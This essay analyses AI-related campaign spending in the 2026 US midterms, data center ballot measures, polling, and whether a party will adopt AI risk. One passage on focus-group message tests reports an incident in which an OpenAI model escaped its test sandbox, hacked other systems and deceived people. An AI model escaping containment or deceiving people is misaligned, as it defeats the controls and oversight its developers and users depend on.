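AI industry groups copied their method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Fairshake built up a huge fund, attacked candidates who wanted stricter rules, and gave money to allies and potential allies in both parties. In 2024, crypto groups spent $40.1 million on the Ohio Senate race, in which the Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his seat. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that year that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career."

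A few such attacks can frighten many politicians early on, when few of them openly support AI regulation. Suppose a group can afford five attacks, each of which cuts its target's chance of re-election by 10 percentage points (both figures are invented). If 20 members of Congress openly support regulation, each faces a one in four chance of attack and an expected loss of 2.5 points. If 200 do, the expected loss falls to 0.25 points.

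Politicians also need to know what will provoke an attack. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reports that Innovation Council Action, a group backed by the White House adviser David Sacks, planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to choose its targets.

The threat of campaign spending weakens when a targeted candidate wins anyway. Brown ran again in 2026 and won, although crypto groups spent $64 million to keep him out of office. Molly White, a writer who tracks political spending by the crypto and AI industries, argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) that much of their leverage came from lawmakers' fear and that this leverage has shrunk.

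### Why primaries suit a small group

Based on the earlier vote arithmetic, a committed group has more influence in a low-turnout primary, where its members can back their issue without abandoning their party. In districts where one party almost always wins the general election, primary voters effectively choose the member of Congress. New York's 12th district, in the middle of Manhattan, is one of these districts. It has the highest income per person of any district in the country, according to WYSU (2026).

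Low turnout also helps rich donors. In a primary with a hypothetical 100,000 voters, $23 million comes to $230 per voter. A primary result can therefore reflect a small group of voters who care about the issue, a few large donations, or both.

The two largest AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and, by late October, $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026).

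### Who paid

Leading the Future, the largest network on the industry's side, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. It wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The network supports Democrats through the super PAC Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

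Most other industry money remained unspent. By June, Meta had put $65 million into two committees that had not yet spent anything, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker. A separate conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, spent smaller sums on Republican Senate candidates.

Three groups did most of the spending for regulation:

- Public First, founded to counter Leading the Future, also has an arm for each party. The AI company Anthropic gave $40 million to its affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, but Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the super PAC network himself.
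- Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, attacks Republicans over their record on AI. One of its leaders, Rob Flaherty, worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign.
- Guardrails Alliance draws money from AI company employees and from unions of teachers and professors. It attacks candidates in both parties.

Super PACs that wanted AI regulation spent more than the industry's, $44.4 million to $27.9 million by Gage's count. White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) gives a slightly higher combined total of $79 million across 68 seats. Outside groups spent $3.69 billion on congressional races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*, so AI groups accounted for only about 2% by either count.

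More money for regulation doesn't imply more public support for it, since much of this money came from people who work in AI and some came from a company that competes with OpenAI. The money Guardrails Alliance received from unions is closer to what a constituency would provide, because unions have members who vote.

### The main contests

The table labels the two sides "industry" and "regulation," although both take money from people in the industry. The sums for New York, South Carolina and Montana come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The sum for Tomorrow Together's Senate advertisements comes from *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026), and the rest come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). "Largely not" describes the two biggest networks' advertisements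 as a whole, based on *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026), and individual advertisements may differ.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Did the advertisements mention AI? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Industry: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Regulation: about $15 million for him | At least one early industry advertisement did | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
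| California 11th | Regulation: Public First backed Scott Wiener (D) | Largely not | Wiener won |
| South Carolina Senate | Industry: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Largely not | Graham lost |
| Ohio and Kansas Senate | Regulation: Tomorrow Together, $2.5 million against Jon Husted and Roger Marshall (R). Industry: $81,000 for Marshall | Yes | Husted and Marshall lost |
| House seats in Arizona, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin | Regulation: Tomorrow Together against four Republicans | Yes | All four lost |
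| North Carolina 1st | Industry: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary. Regulation: Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her | Industry largely not, Guardrails Alliance yes | Buckhout lost |
| Montana 1st | Industry: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R). Regulation: Guardrails Alliance against him | Industry largely not, Guardrails Alliance yes | Flint lost |
| Colorado 8th | Regulation: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in his primary, then $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Largely not, at least from Public First | Rutinel won |
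| Alabama 2nd | Regulation: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Largely not | Marques lost |

The New York primary was the most expensive test of whether the industry could punish a candidate for supporting AI regulation. Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future attacked him and he lost, but the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the nomination still went to an advocate of regulation. The side with more money also lost. Because both leading candidates favored AI safety, voters who cared about it could not easily use it to choose between them, so the result is weak evidence of how many such voters there were.

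Wiener is a California state senator whose bill requiring AI companies to be more transparent divided the industry. His victory will give Congress a member who knows the subject well. But it is weak evidence of a constituency for AI risk, because San Francisco reliably elects Democrats and Wiener was already prominent there for other reasons.

Leading the Future spent more in South Carolina, where it backed Darline Graham, than in any other competitive general election. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline," so Graham had to defend herself on a subject that the network's advertisements generally avoided. Gage found $3.2 million of spending on Graham in official filings, while Stan put the total at $4.8 million.

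Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won Michigan's Senate seat, came closer than any other candidate in a competitive race to campaigning on catastrophic risk. He called AI the most important issue going into election day, and he wants a ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. Guardrails Alliance backed him, while Alliance for a Better Future spent about $1 million on his opponent. El-Sayed tied AI to jobs and affordability, so his voters may not have been thinking about extinction. But the result shows that a candidate can call for a ban on superintelligence and still win statewide.

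### How easy it is to win six out of six

Crypto and AI super PACs often support candidates who are going to win anyway. This earns goodwill and makes a group's record look impressive. Fairshake boasted of winning 86 of its 93 races in 2026. White found that the group won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Safe contests made up 61% of the races that crypto and AI groups entered and 18% of their spending. None of the major networks backed an underdog.

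Leading the Future did the same in the Texas primaries, where American Mission spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on another candidate, Steinmann. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out that neither race was close, since both candidates won without a run-off. Such spending isn't evidence that voters agreed with the donors, but it can still affect policy. Sledge told The Intercept's podcast that a few friends in Congress who can stop regulation may be as useful as members who can pass laws.

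Tomorrow Together's record looks more impressive, but a group could match it without changing a vote. It spent in six races and all six of its targets lost, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. If each target had a 90% chance of losing without the group's spending, and the races didn't affect each other, the chance that all six would lose anyway was 0.9⁶ = 0.53.

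If its advertisements raise each candidate's chance of winning from 90% to 95%, the chance of six wins becomes 0.95⁶ = 0.74, only about 1.4 times the chance without them. Someone who initially thought the advertisements were as likely to work as not should be only about 58% confident that they work after seeing all six candidates win.

Tomorrow Together's targets may not have looked so weak. Democrats had not won a Senate race in Kansas since 1932, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). If each of the six Republicans had a 50% chance of winning, and the races were independent, the chance of all six losing would be 1 in 64.

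But congressional races in the same year are far from independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a good national year for Democrats, in which each target has a 90% chance of losing, and a 50% chance of a bad one, in which each has a 10% chance. Each target still has a 50% chance of losing overall, but the chance that all six lose is about 27%. A record that would be remarkable if the races were independent can easily be ordinary when a national swing affects them all.

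### What the Democratic victory explains

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, taking at least seven Republican Senate seats and, by Gage's count, more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of campaign spending is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave, since most of the candidates Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance attacked were Republicans.

Candidates backed by the side not usually associated with their party offer a rough check. The next table covers general-election candidates outside safe seats who, according to White and Gage, were backed by Leading the Future, Alliance for a Better Future or Public First, including in their primaries.

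| Who backed the candidate | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Industry groups | 1 of 1 | 0 of 7 |
| Public First | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

A candidate's party predicts these results almost perfectly, and knowing which side of the AI fight backed the candidate adds very little. In Florida's 25th district, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, backed by Leading the Future, beat Republican Scott Singer, backed by Public First. If AI policy had decided many of these races, Republicans backed by Public First should have done noticeably better than those backed by the industry. They won one of five races, while the industry-backed Republicans won none of seven, a difference too small to mean much.

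Gage credits the two attacking groups with a record of 11 for 11, which counts Husted twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten candidates they opposed were Republicans. The tenth, whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California. The national Democratic wave doesn't explain his loss, though a local challenger can beat an incumbent for many other reasons.

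AI could also have contributed to the wave itself. Just before election day, Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) argued that Democrats may have found a winning message in tying Republicans to unpopular technology companies. If that message won votes across the country, comparing Democrats with each other would miss the effect, because all of them would have benefited. But AI rarely came first in the polls, so this was probably not a large part of the victory.

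### Advertisements about something else

Voters can respond to a super PAC's advertisement without learning what its donors want. Public First and Leading the Future spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, and Curi reports that their television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that at least seven congressional candidates in Texas got more than $2.8 million from AI super PACs with names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC. The advertisement for Gober did not mention AI.

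Donors can have good reasons to run ads about subjects other than AI. They care about who wins, and a message about the cost of living may win more votes. Politicians can look up who paid for the ads, so they still see the threat. But the strategy suggests that neither network's advisers thought AI was the subject most likely to persuade the voters they needed.

An early attack on Bores was an exception. It said laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules and crush innovation. Sledge suggests that the industry's groups became less conspicuous in the fall because of this race and growing anger about data centers and jobs.

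Candidates' choices are better evidence of what voters want. Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with Democratic advertisements about holding the industry to account. It found only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. It argues that campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them, so more than a hundred campaigns must have found that this message worked.

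The argument is reasonable, since a candidate who picks a bad message may lose the election. But campaigns copy each other, and Tech Oversight's category is broad. It includes a Nevada advertisement about a governor's links to Trump's billionaire donors, and most of the other advertisements concerned corruption or the cost of living. Some candidates warned about AI's dangers, but the count doesn't show how many of those warnings concerned catastrophe.

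### What would separate voters' demand from donors' money

Six races are too few to measure the effect of AI advertisements by comparing districts. Such a comparison would test whether the vote swung further in districts where a group attacked a Republican than in similar districts where it didn't. If the swing in individual districts typically differs from the average by 4 points (an invented but plausible figure), the average of six districts has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Detecting an issue public that moved the margin by 0.8 points, as in the earlier example, would take about 200 targeted races.

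An experiment within one district would be more informative. A campaign could randomly assign neighborhoods to get mail about a candidate's position on AI, equally expensive mail about the same candidate's position on prices, or no mail. If both kinds of mail changed the same number of votes, money would be enough to explain the effect. If the AI mail changed more, voters would be responding to the subject. Splitting the AI mail between data centers and loss of control would show which danger they cared about.

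Contests between members of the same party also help, because party loyalty can't decide them. The most useful ones would have candidates who clearly disagree about AI, unlike Bores and Lasher. Pollsters could ask voters in such a primary whether they knew the candidates' positions on AI and whether the issue changed their vote.

If a candidate who campaigns on AI attracts hundreds of small donors and volunteers from inside the district, those supporters are probably part of an issue public, because money can't easily buy that kind of support. The volunteer who canvassed for Bores found voters unusually interested in AI, and similar reports from districts without large AI spending would strengthen the evidence for an issue public. In July, Axios judged in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. Hiscott and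 Hendrycks, who favor regulation and had good reason to claim a victory for it, still wrote after the election that AI's effect on the congressional results was unclear.

Politicians may act without waiting for better evidence. Stein (2026) argues in *A big tech election* that politicians' beliefs about what drove an election result may influence their votes in office more than their districts' preferences do. Advocates therefore hurried to interpret the results. Two days after the election, the Future of Life Institute published a statement by its head of US policy titled *The pro-human movement is winning* (Kleinman, 2026), and Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's fight against regulation. Leading the Future, which still had about $20 million, said that 2028 would show who really cared. If enough members of Congress believe that AI money is a liability or that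 voters want regulation, they will act as if a constituency exists, whether or not one does. But that belief could disappear after one expensive defeat in 2028.

### Pledges without money

Groups that can't afford advertisements can ask candidates to sign a pledge, as PauseAI France did around municipal elections. Mayors can't regulate the training of advanced AI, but local politicians in France influence national politics. Delegates from municipal councils are the great majority of the electors who choose the country's senators, and a presidential candidate needs signatures from 500 elected officials to get on the ballot.

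Signing a pledge carries almost no political risk for a candidate if no rival objects and nobody checks afterwards whether the candidate kept it. A pledge constrains politicians only when they expect to lose votes by breaking it. PauseAI France had just over a hundred paying members in mid-2026, and France has about 35,000 municipalities, so in nearly all of them the group could not have threatened a mayor's re-election. For now, the signatures are mainly useful for identifying politicians who are willing to meet with campaigners.

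## Whether anger about data centers, jobs and children carries over

Opponents of data centers can threaten local politicians, whereas PauseAI France could not threaten a mayor's re-election. In February 2026 the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers. Residents gathered enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the November ballot, and about 80% of voters chose to overturn them, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed by then. Campaigners on catastrophic risk would like to draw some of that energy to their own cause.

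Campaigners against catastrophic AI risk could gain mass support through carry-over or through a coalition. Carry-over means that people drawn in by a present harm come to support measures against catastrophic risk. In a coalition, each group keeps its own aim and helps the others because they share an opponent or can trade favors. A Wilmington resident could join a coalition while caring only about Wilmington, but might leave once the town was safe.

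Polls don't show carry-over just because many respondents both oppose data centers and want more AI regulation. In CBS News' exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, and in Annenberg's summer survey, 68% of adult citizens said the government had done too little to regulate AI. If these opinions were unrelated, about 52% of people would hold both (0.76 × 0.68), and about two thirds of data center opponents would want more regulation, the same share as among everybody else. Evidence of carry-over would have to show that people's views or actions changed after they got involved, and changed more than those of similar people who didn't.

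### The ballot measures

In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, Bonatesta (2026) counted 41 local ballot contests about data centers held on November 3. The side opposing data centers won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have allowed or endorsed them. In Lundry's wider count, the restrictive side won 46 of 47 contests and 73% of about 260,000 votes.

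Lundry also grouped the measures by what they asked:

| What voters decided | Measures | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they want data centers (advisory) | 10 | 81% |
| A specific project | 6 | 79% |
| A ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| A moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| A ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| A process rule that never mentions data centers | 5 | 51% |

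The last measure, in Perry, Ohio, passed with 87% of the vote. It requires developers who want certain tax breaks to give the community a financial guarantee. The restrictive side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three quarters of the 430 voters rejected a proposal to require an outside review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

Lundry concludes that voters reject a data center they can picture but split closely on procedural measures. That is discouraging for anyone who wants to put rules for AI developers to a vote, since those rules are procedures for something voters can't see from their homes. But five procedural measures is a very small sample, and excluding Harwood raises their average to 57%.

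Like the nuclear freeze referendums, these landslides do not show how much the issue matters to people when they choose candidates. In 2026, 62% of Republican voters opposed a data center in their community, yet they voted mostly for Republicans. The ballot measures also covered only a few places, with a combined vote roughly equal to that of a single congressional district, and many of those places already faced a project or had watched a neighboring town deal with one.

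The work of getting the measures on the ballot is better evidence of commitment. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half began as citizens' initiatives. People had to collect signatures for these. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan grassroots group, backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

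Politicians have also responded to opposition to data centers. An August memo from the Republican Senate campaign committee reportedly called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck," and the Ohio senator later lost. Andrew Mamo, the Democratic campaign adviser, said the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes hard-line positions in the platforms of the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. By the five tests, opponents of data centers are much closer to being a mass constituency than anyone organizing around catastrophic risk.

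### What the voters objected to

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports the reasons opponents gave in response to an open-ended question in spring 2026. Half mentioned the resources data centers use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution. About a fifth cited local quality of life, and a similar share cited costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining answers were about AI itself.

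Lundry thinks the votes were mainly about electricity bills, which ranked first when TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centers. Bills look less dominant in other polls. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, cites Pew figures showing that 39% of Americans think data centers harm the environment and 38% think they raise home energy costs. Neither concern is about extinction, and the 15% who chose "AI harms" in TrueDot's survey could have meant lost jobs or chatbots that hurt children, so catastrophe was probably the main worry of only a small share of opponents.

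People are more likely to mention AI when a survey brings it up. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* listed five factors that might affect people's opinion of data centers, including AI development. Close to 80% of both supporters and opponents said they considered all five. When the researchers asked an open-ended question, opponents' most common words were "water," "resources" and "environment."

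Some unease about AI may still contribute to these practical complaints. Gallup copied the wording of its data center question from an older one about nuclear power plants, and 71% opposed a data center in their area while 53% opposed a nuclear plant. Nuclear plants also take up land and use water, although they add to the power supply. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily argued at the Newsweek webinar that broader anxieties about AI affect how people see data centers. According to Mills, people in Brent Buchanan's focus groups called data centers "soulless," and some wondered whether the centers would expand surveillance.

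If Persily is right, some people vote against data centers because they already feel uneasy about AI and a data center is the only part of AI on their ballot. Campaigners would then need to do less to make these people worry about AI, but they would still have to turn vague unease into support for particular rules.

### The gateway argument

Alex McCoy, who leads work with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, and John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, think present harms can lead people to care about catastrophic risk. They told Transformer that jobs, surveillance, children and data centers are the issues that will draw people to a protest. McCoy calls these the "symptoms" and says the disease is investors and executives who answer to nobody. Sherman cares most about extinction but wants to take "side roads to get to the destination."

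McCoy and Sherman want slightly different things. McCoy mostly describes a coalition between AI safety and groups that have more power. Sherman's approach of reaching people through other issues works only if their concern then widens. The full argument therefore has three premises: present harms draw people in, these harms and the risk of catastrophe both come from unaccountable companies, and people who see this start to worry about catastrophe too.

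The ballot measures and the earlier message tests support the claim that present harms draw people in. But the campaigns people join have local goals, and a group may stop meeting once it achieves its goal. Conserve Ohio is an encouraging exception because it works across many towns, but it has not taken up other dangers.

Catastrophic risk only partly shares a cause with the harms people are already angry about. Companies that are in a hurry and have little oversight may well pass costs on to a town and also cut corners on safety. But the risk also has a technical cause, which is that developers cannot reliably check what goals a system has learned. Even a government laboratory, or a company fully accountable to the public, could lose control of what it built.

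Voters also don't always blame the companies. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the facilities themselves. An organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural Texans resented the people who were closing their schools while "giving billions to data centers," which sounds like a complaint about the state government. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, instead interprets the election as a revolt against tech oligarchs.

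Some opponents of data centers might accept them on better terms. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports that support for statewide moratoriums softens if AI companies commit to paying the related electricity costs and reducing local environmental damage. Companies could therefore shrink this constituency fairly cheaply without addressing catastrophic risk, though people whose main grievance is unaccountable power would presumably be harder to win over this way.

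The claim that concern widens has the least support. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 40% of President Trump's "MAGA" supporters opposed a data center within 10 miles of home, but only 27% wanted to pause the development of advanced AI. So at least 13% opposed the data center without favoring a pause. Nearly 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations. Those supporters could still want strict rules, but the poll shows that opposing a data center doesn't automatically turn people against AI.

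Other surveys also find that people judge AI and data centers separately. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) found in September that Americans had mixed views of AI and overwhelmingly negative views of data centers, and that a majority used AI at least once a day. About half of PauseAI Australia's recruits were much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI, which suggests that people can join such a group without adopting its main concern.

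Sherman himself was drawn in by a warning about extinction, not by anger about data centers, jobs or children. He told Transformer that he knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME, which predicts that everyone will die. One person's story is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a blunt warning most people find unpersuasive can still recruit a few very committed ones.

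### The Engagious dial tests

The research firm Engagious came closest to testing the gateway argument directly. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, on July 28–29 and on August 13 and 20, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a message to show which parts they like.

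Engagious recommends a script that starts with current problems, including jobs, data centers and harm to children. The script then covers an emerging problem and then future ones, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, or AI itself becomes a threat. It ends with six government measures. Engagious expected that raising current concerns first would earn enough credibility to make catastrophic risk believable.

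The July script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, to support its warnings of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The result complicates the gateway argument that distrust of the companies leads people to worry about catastrophe, because distrust can also make people dismiss a warning that comes from a company's boss.

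Engagious then used a real incident in place of the executives. In an episode involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, an OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox" (a closed test environment), hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that talk of future dangers no longer sounded like fearmongering.

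So the incident probably did more than the opening about jobs and children to make catastrophe believable. The tests can't show whether the opening helped at all, because Engagious describes no group that heard about the incident without the opening. The firm also made other changes between rounds. For the August script, it added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done poorly, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing.

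Engagious does not report how many people took part or who paid for the work. Focus groups are usually small, and participants can influence one another. The tests measured reactions to a script people had just heard, so they cannot show whether anyone was still worried a month later or had acted on it. Participants also heard a techno-optimistic script and disbelieved many of its promises, but a real opponent would choose better arguments, probably starting with China, which already worried some of the conservative men.

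A larger experiment could separate these effects by randomly assigning people to hear about present harms, the incident, both or neither. If anger about present harms carries over, people who heard only about those harms would support rules on catastrophic risk more than people who heard neither message. If hearing about present harms raised support only in combination with the incident, campaigners could talk about those harms in advance but would have to wait for an incident before doing so increased support.

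A result from July suggests that campaigners may not need to change people's fears to win support for their policies. Participants supported all six measures tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reports of worrying incidents, a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, and more local control over data centers. Conservatives liked the measures better than "more regulation" in general. But agreement with AI rules was already common, and the tests did not measure whether people would work or vote for them.

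### What each policy would do

Even a successful campaign on present harms could leave catastrophic risk where it was, depending on what the new supporters get passed.

A local data center ban does little on its own to slow the development of dangerous AI systems, because the developer can build elsewhere. Many of the November measures ban sites above 25 megawatts, which would keep the largest training centers out of those towns. Bans would slow development only if so many places adopted them that AI companies could not get the computing power they wanted. Statewide moratoriums would come closer to that, though they could still push construction into other states or abroad. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause on new data centers, and 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary one in a Bowling Green State University poll cited in *Map shows how data center measures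 fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

Someone who supports a data center ban because of power bills has no particular reason to support rules for the most capable AI models. Someone who supports it to have a say in what gets built might have a reason, since both policies let the public say no to a company. But that person may want the town to decide, and may trust a federal agency no more than the developer.

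Help for workers has less to do with AI risk. The Center for Humane Technology's *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, a guide for candidates, suggests tax breaks for companies that keep their workers, retraining, and benefits for people who lose their jobs. These policies would help people live with more capable AI but wouldn't make the AI safer. If workers felt protected, the policies could also weaken the demand to slow AI down.

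Child-safety rules for chatbots offer a better route in principle. The guide proposes limits on flattery, human-like design and features that keep children talking. A company could follow all of these rules and still train a system it could not control. But a parent who thinks a company should prove a chatbot safe before children use it has accepted the main idea behind testing frontier models (the most capable systems) before release. The guide similarly compares AI products to cars, which must have working brakes and seat belts.

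The parent could also be satisfied once the chatbot is safe for children, and by then it may be late. Nick Penniman of Issue One, a political reform group, said at the Newsweek webinar that he understood starting with kids but thought there was too little time to go issue by issue. Liability has a similar limit. The guide proposes that the law treat AI as a product, so that injured families can sue more easily, but Persily thinks existing liability law is inadequate for existential risk. People sue after they have been harmed, and nobody would be left to do so after extinction.

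A licensing rule for frontier models would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing them. Of these policies, it is the only one aimed directly at catastrophic risk, though it would work only if the government's tests could detect dangerous behavior. A rule that applied only at release would also miss systems that companies use internally, and developers in other countries would need similar rules. Data center opponents and parents may well tell pollsters they support licensing. Campaigners need some of them to collect signatures for it, as Wilmington's residents did over their rezonings, and there is no good evidence yet that many would.

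## Whether a major party will make AI risk its issue

Campaigners who can't recruit enough people to collect signatures for a licensing rule might still get the rule if a major party campaigned for it. A party already has the voters, donors and legislators that PauseAI lacks. As of December 2026, the Democrats are closer to taking up AI than the Republicans, but most of their campaigning on it concerns data centers, power bills and rich companies.

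### What counts as adoption

Parties take positions on hundreds of issues. Only a few become signature issues, which voters associate with the party and which its politicians can't easily drop. Five signs set them apart:

1. The party's national platform commits it to a specific policy.
2. Its leaders raise the issue in major speeches without being asked.
3. The contenders for its presidential nomination agree on the main demand.
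4. Its members of Congress vote for bills on the issue almost as a bloc, while most of the other party votes against.
5. Voters name the party as the one they trust on it.

The Democrats' support for abortion rights shows all five, but a few keen legislators are not enough for any of them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) quotes a count of at least 22 politicians who responded within a day by calling for legislation. Nineteen of them were Democrats, only about one in fifteen of the party's governors and members of Congress.

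Some of the signs can also appear for an issue that doesn't last. In 1984 the Democratic platform included the nuclear freeze and every major contender supported it, but the issue still faded from the general election.

### Why parties take up new issues

According to the theory of issue ownership, which the political scientist John Petrocik set out in 1996, voters habitually trust one party more than the other on a given issue because of the groups it represents and its record in office. Each party tries to make elections about the issues it owns. A party can also own an issue temporarily, on what Petrocik called a lease, while the other party is in power and handling the issue badly.

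In *Issue Evolution* (1989), Edward Carmines and James Stimson used the example of race to explain how an issue can come to define the parties. In 1964 the Democratic president, Lyndon Johnson, signed the Civil Rights Act, and his Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater, voted against it. Voters could now see a clear difference between the parties that had been blurred, and over the following years many changed parties or chose their first one accordingly. Politicians moved before most voters did, so a party might adopt AI risk while few people vote on it, though most new issues fade without changing either party.

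*Political Entrepreneurs* (2020), by Catherine De Vries and Sara Hobolt, argues that established parties prefer familiar issues that unite their own voters, and that challengers gain by raising issues that divide them, as parties hostile to the European Union did across Europe. New parties rarely win in the US, so American challengers do this in primaries, as Donald Trump did with trade and immigration in 2016. A challenger could use AI in the same way, because it divides both coalitions. Democrats depend on unions and technology donors, and Republicans depend on business and on voters who distrust big companies.

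### Neither party owns AI yet

Three polls from the fall of 2026 asked which party people trusted on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports one by the New York Times and Siena. The other two are *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) and *Americans Are Divided on AI* (Navigator Research, 2026).

| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone else |
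|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, published September 15 | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, published September 29 | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| Navigator, October 1–5 | 32% | 23% | 44% |

The Democratic lead differs by 15 points between the first two polls. If each poll reached about 1,000 people, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 8 points. Trump spent the two weeks between them dismissing warnings about AI, which may have reduced trust in his party, but the polls also differed in their questions and samples. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published on September 22, also reported a significant Democratic advantage.

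The last column is the best evidence that neither party owns the issue. In Navigator Research's poll, 44% trusted neither party on AI or weren't sure, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration. Democrats have something closer to Petrocik's lease. In the same poll, 52% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 33% approved. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that 57% thought he had handled it poorly, up 7 points since March. Such a lease would end when Trump leaves office, unless Democrats had built their own record by then. None of these polls asked whom people trust to prevent a catastrophe, so voters who trust Democrats on AI may be thinking only of their electricity bills.

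### The Democrats

*The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) argued in February 2026 that the American left had refused to engage seriously with the technology and preferred to hate, mock and ignore it. That changed within months. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports an analysis of nearly 30,000 X posts and 3,868 press releases by possible Democratic presidential contenders. Between January and mid-October, their mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases, where only jobs and the economy came up more often. Reset Tech, a nonprofit that wants more regulation of technology, commissioned the analysis.

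Several contenders have gone beyond the usual complaints. Beeton collects what they said in the days after Coxon's resignation:

- Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois spoke of "the threat AI poses to humanity" and called for immediate action from Washington.
- Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut accused the companies of racing to build a "death machine" and wanted rules that would let research continue safely.
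- Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, proposed a federal agency and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models.
- Pete Buttigieg, a former transportation secretary, said on television that AI "of course" threatens humanity, and compared the rules he wants to those for nuclear energy and aviation.
- Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two bills on AI safety and audits.

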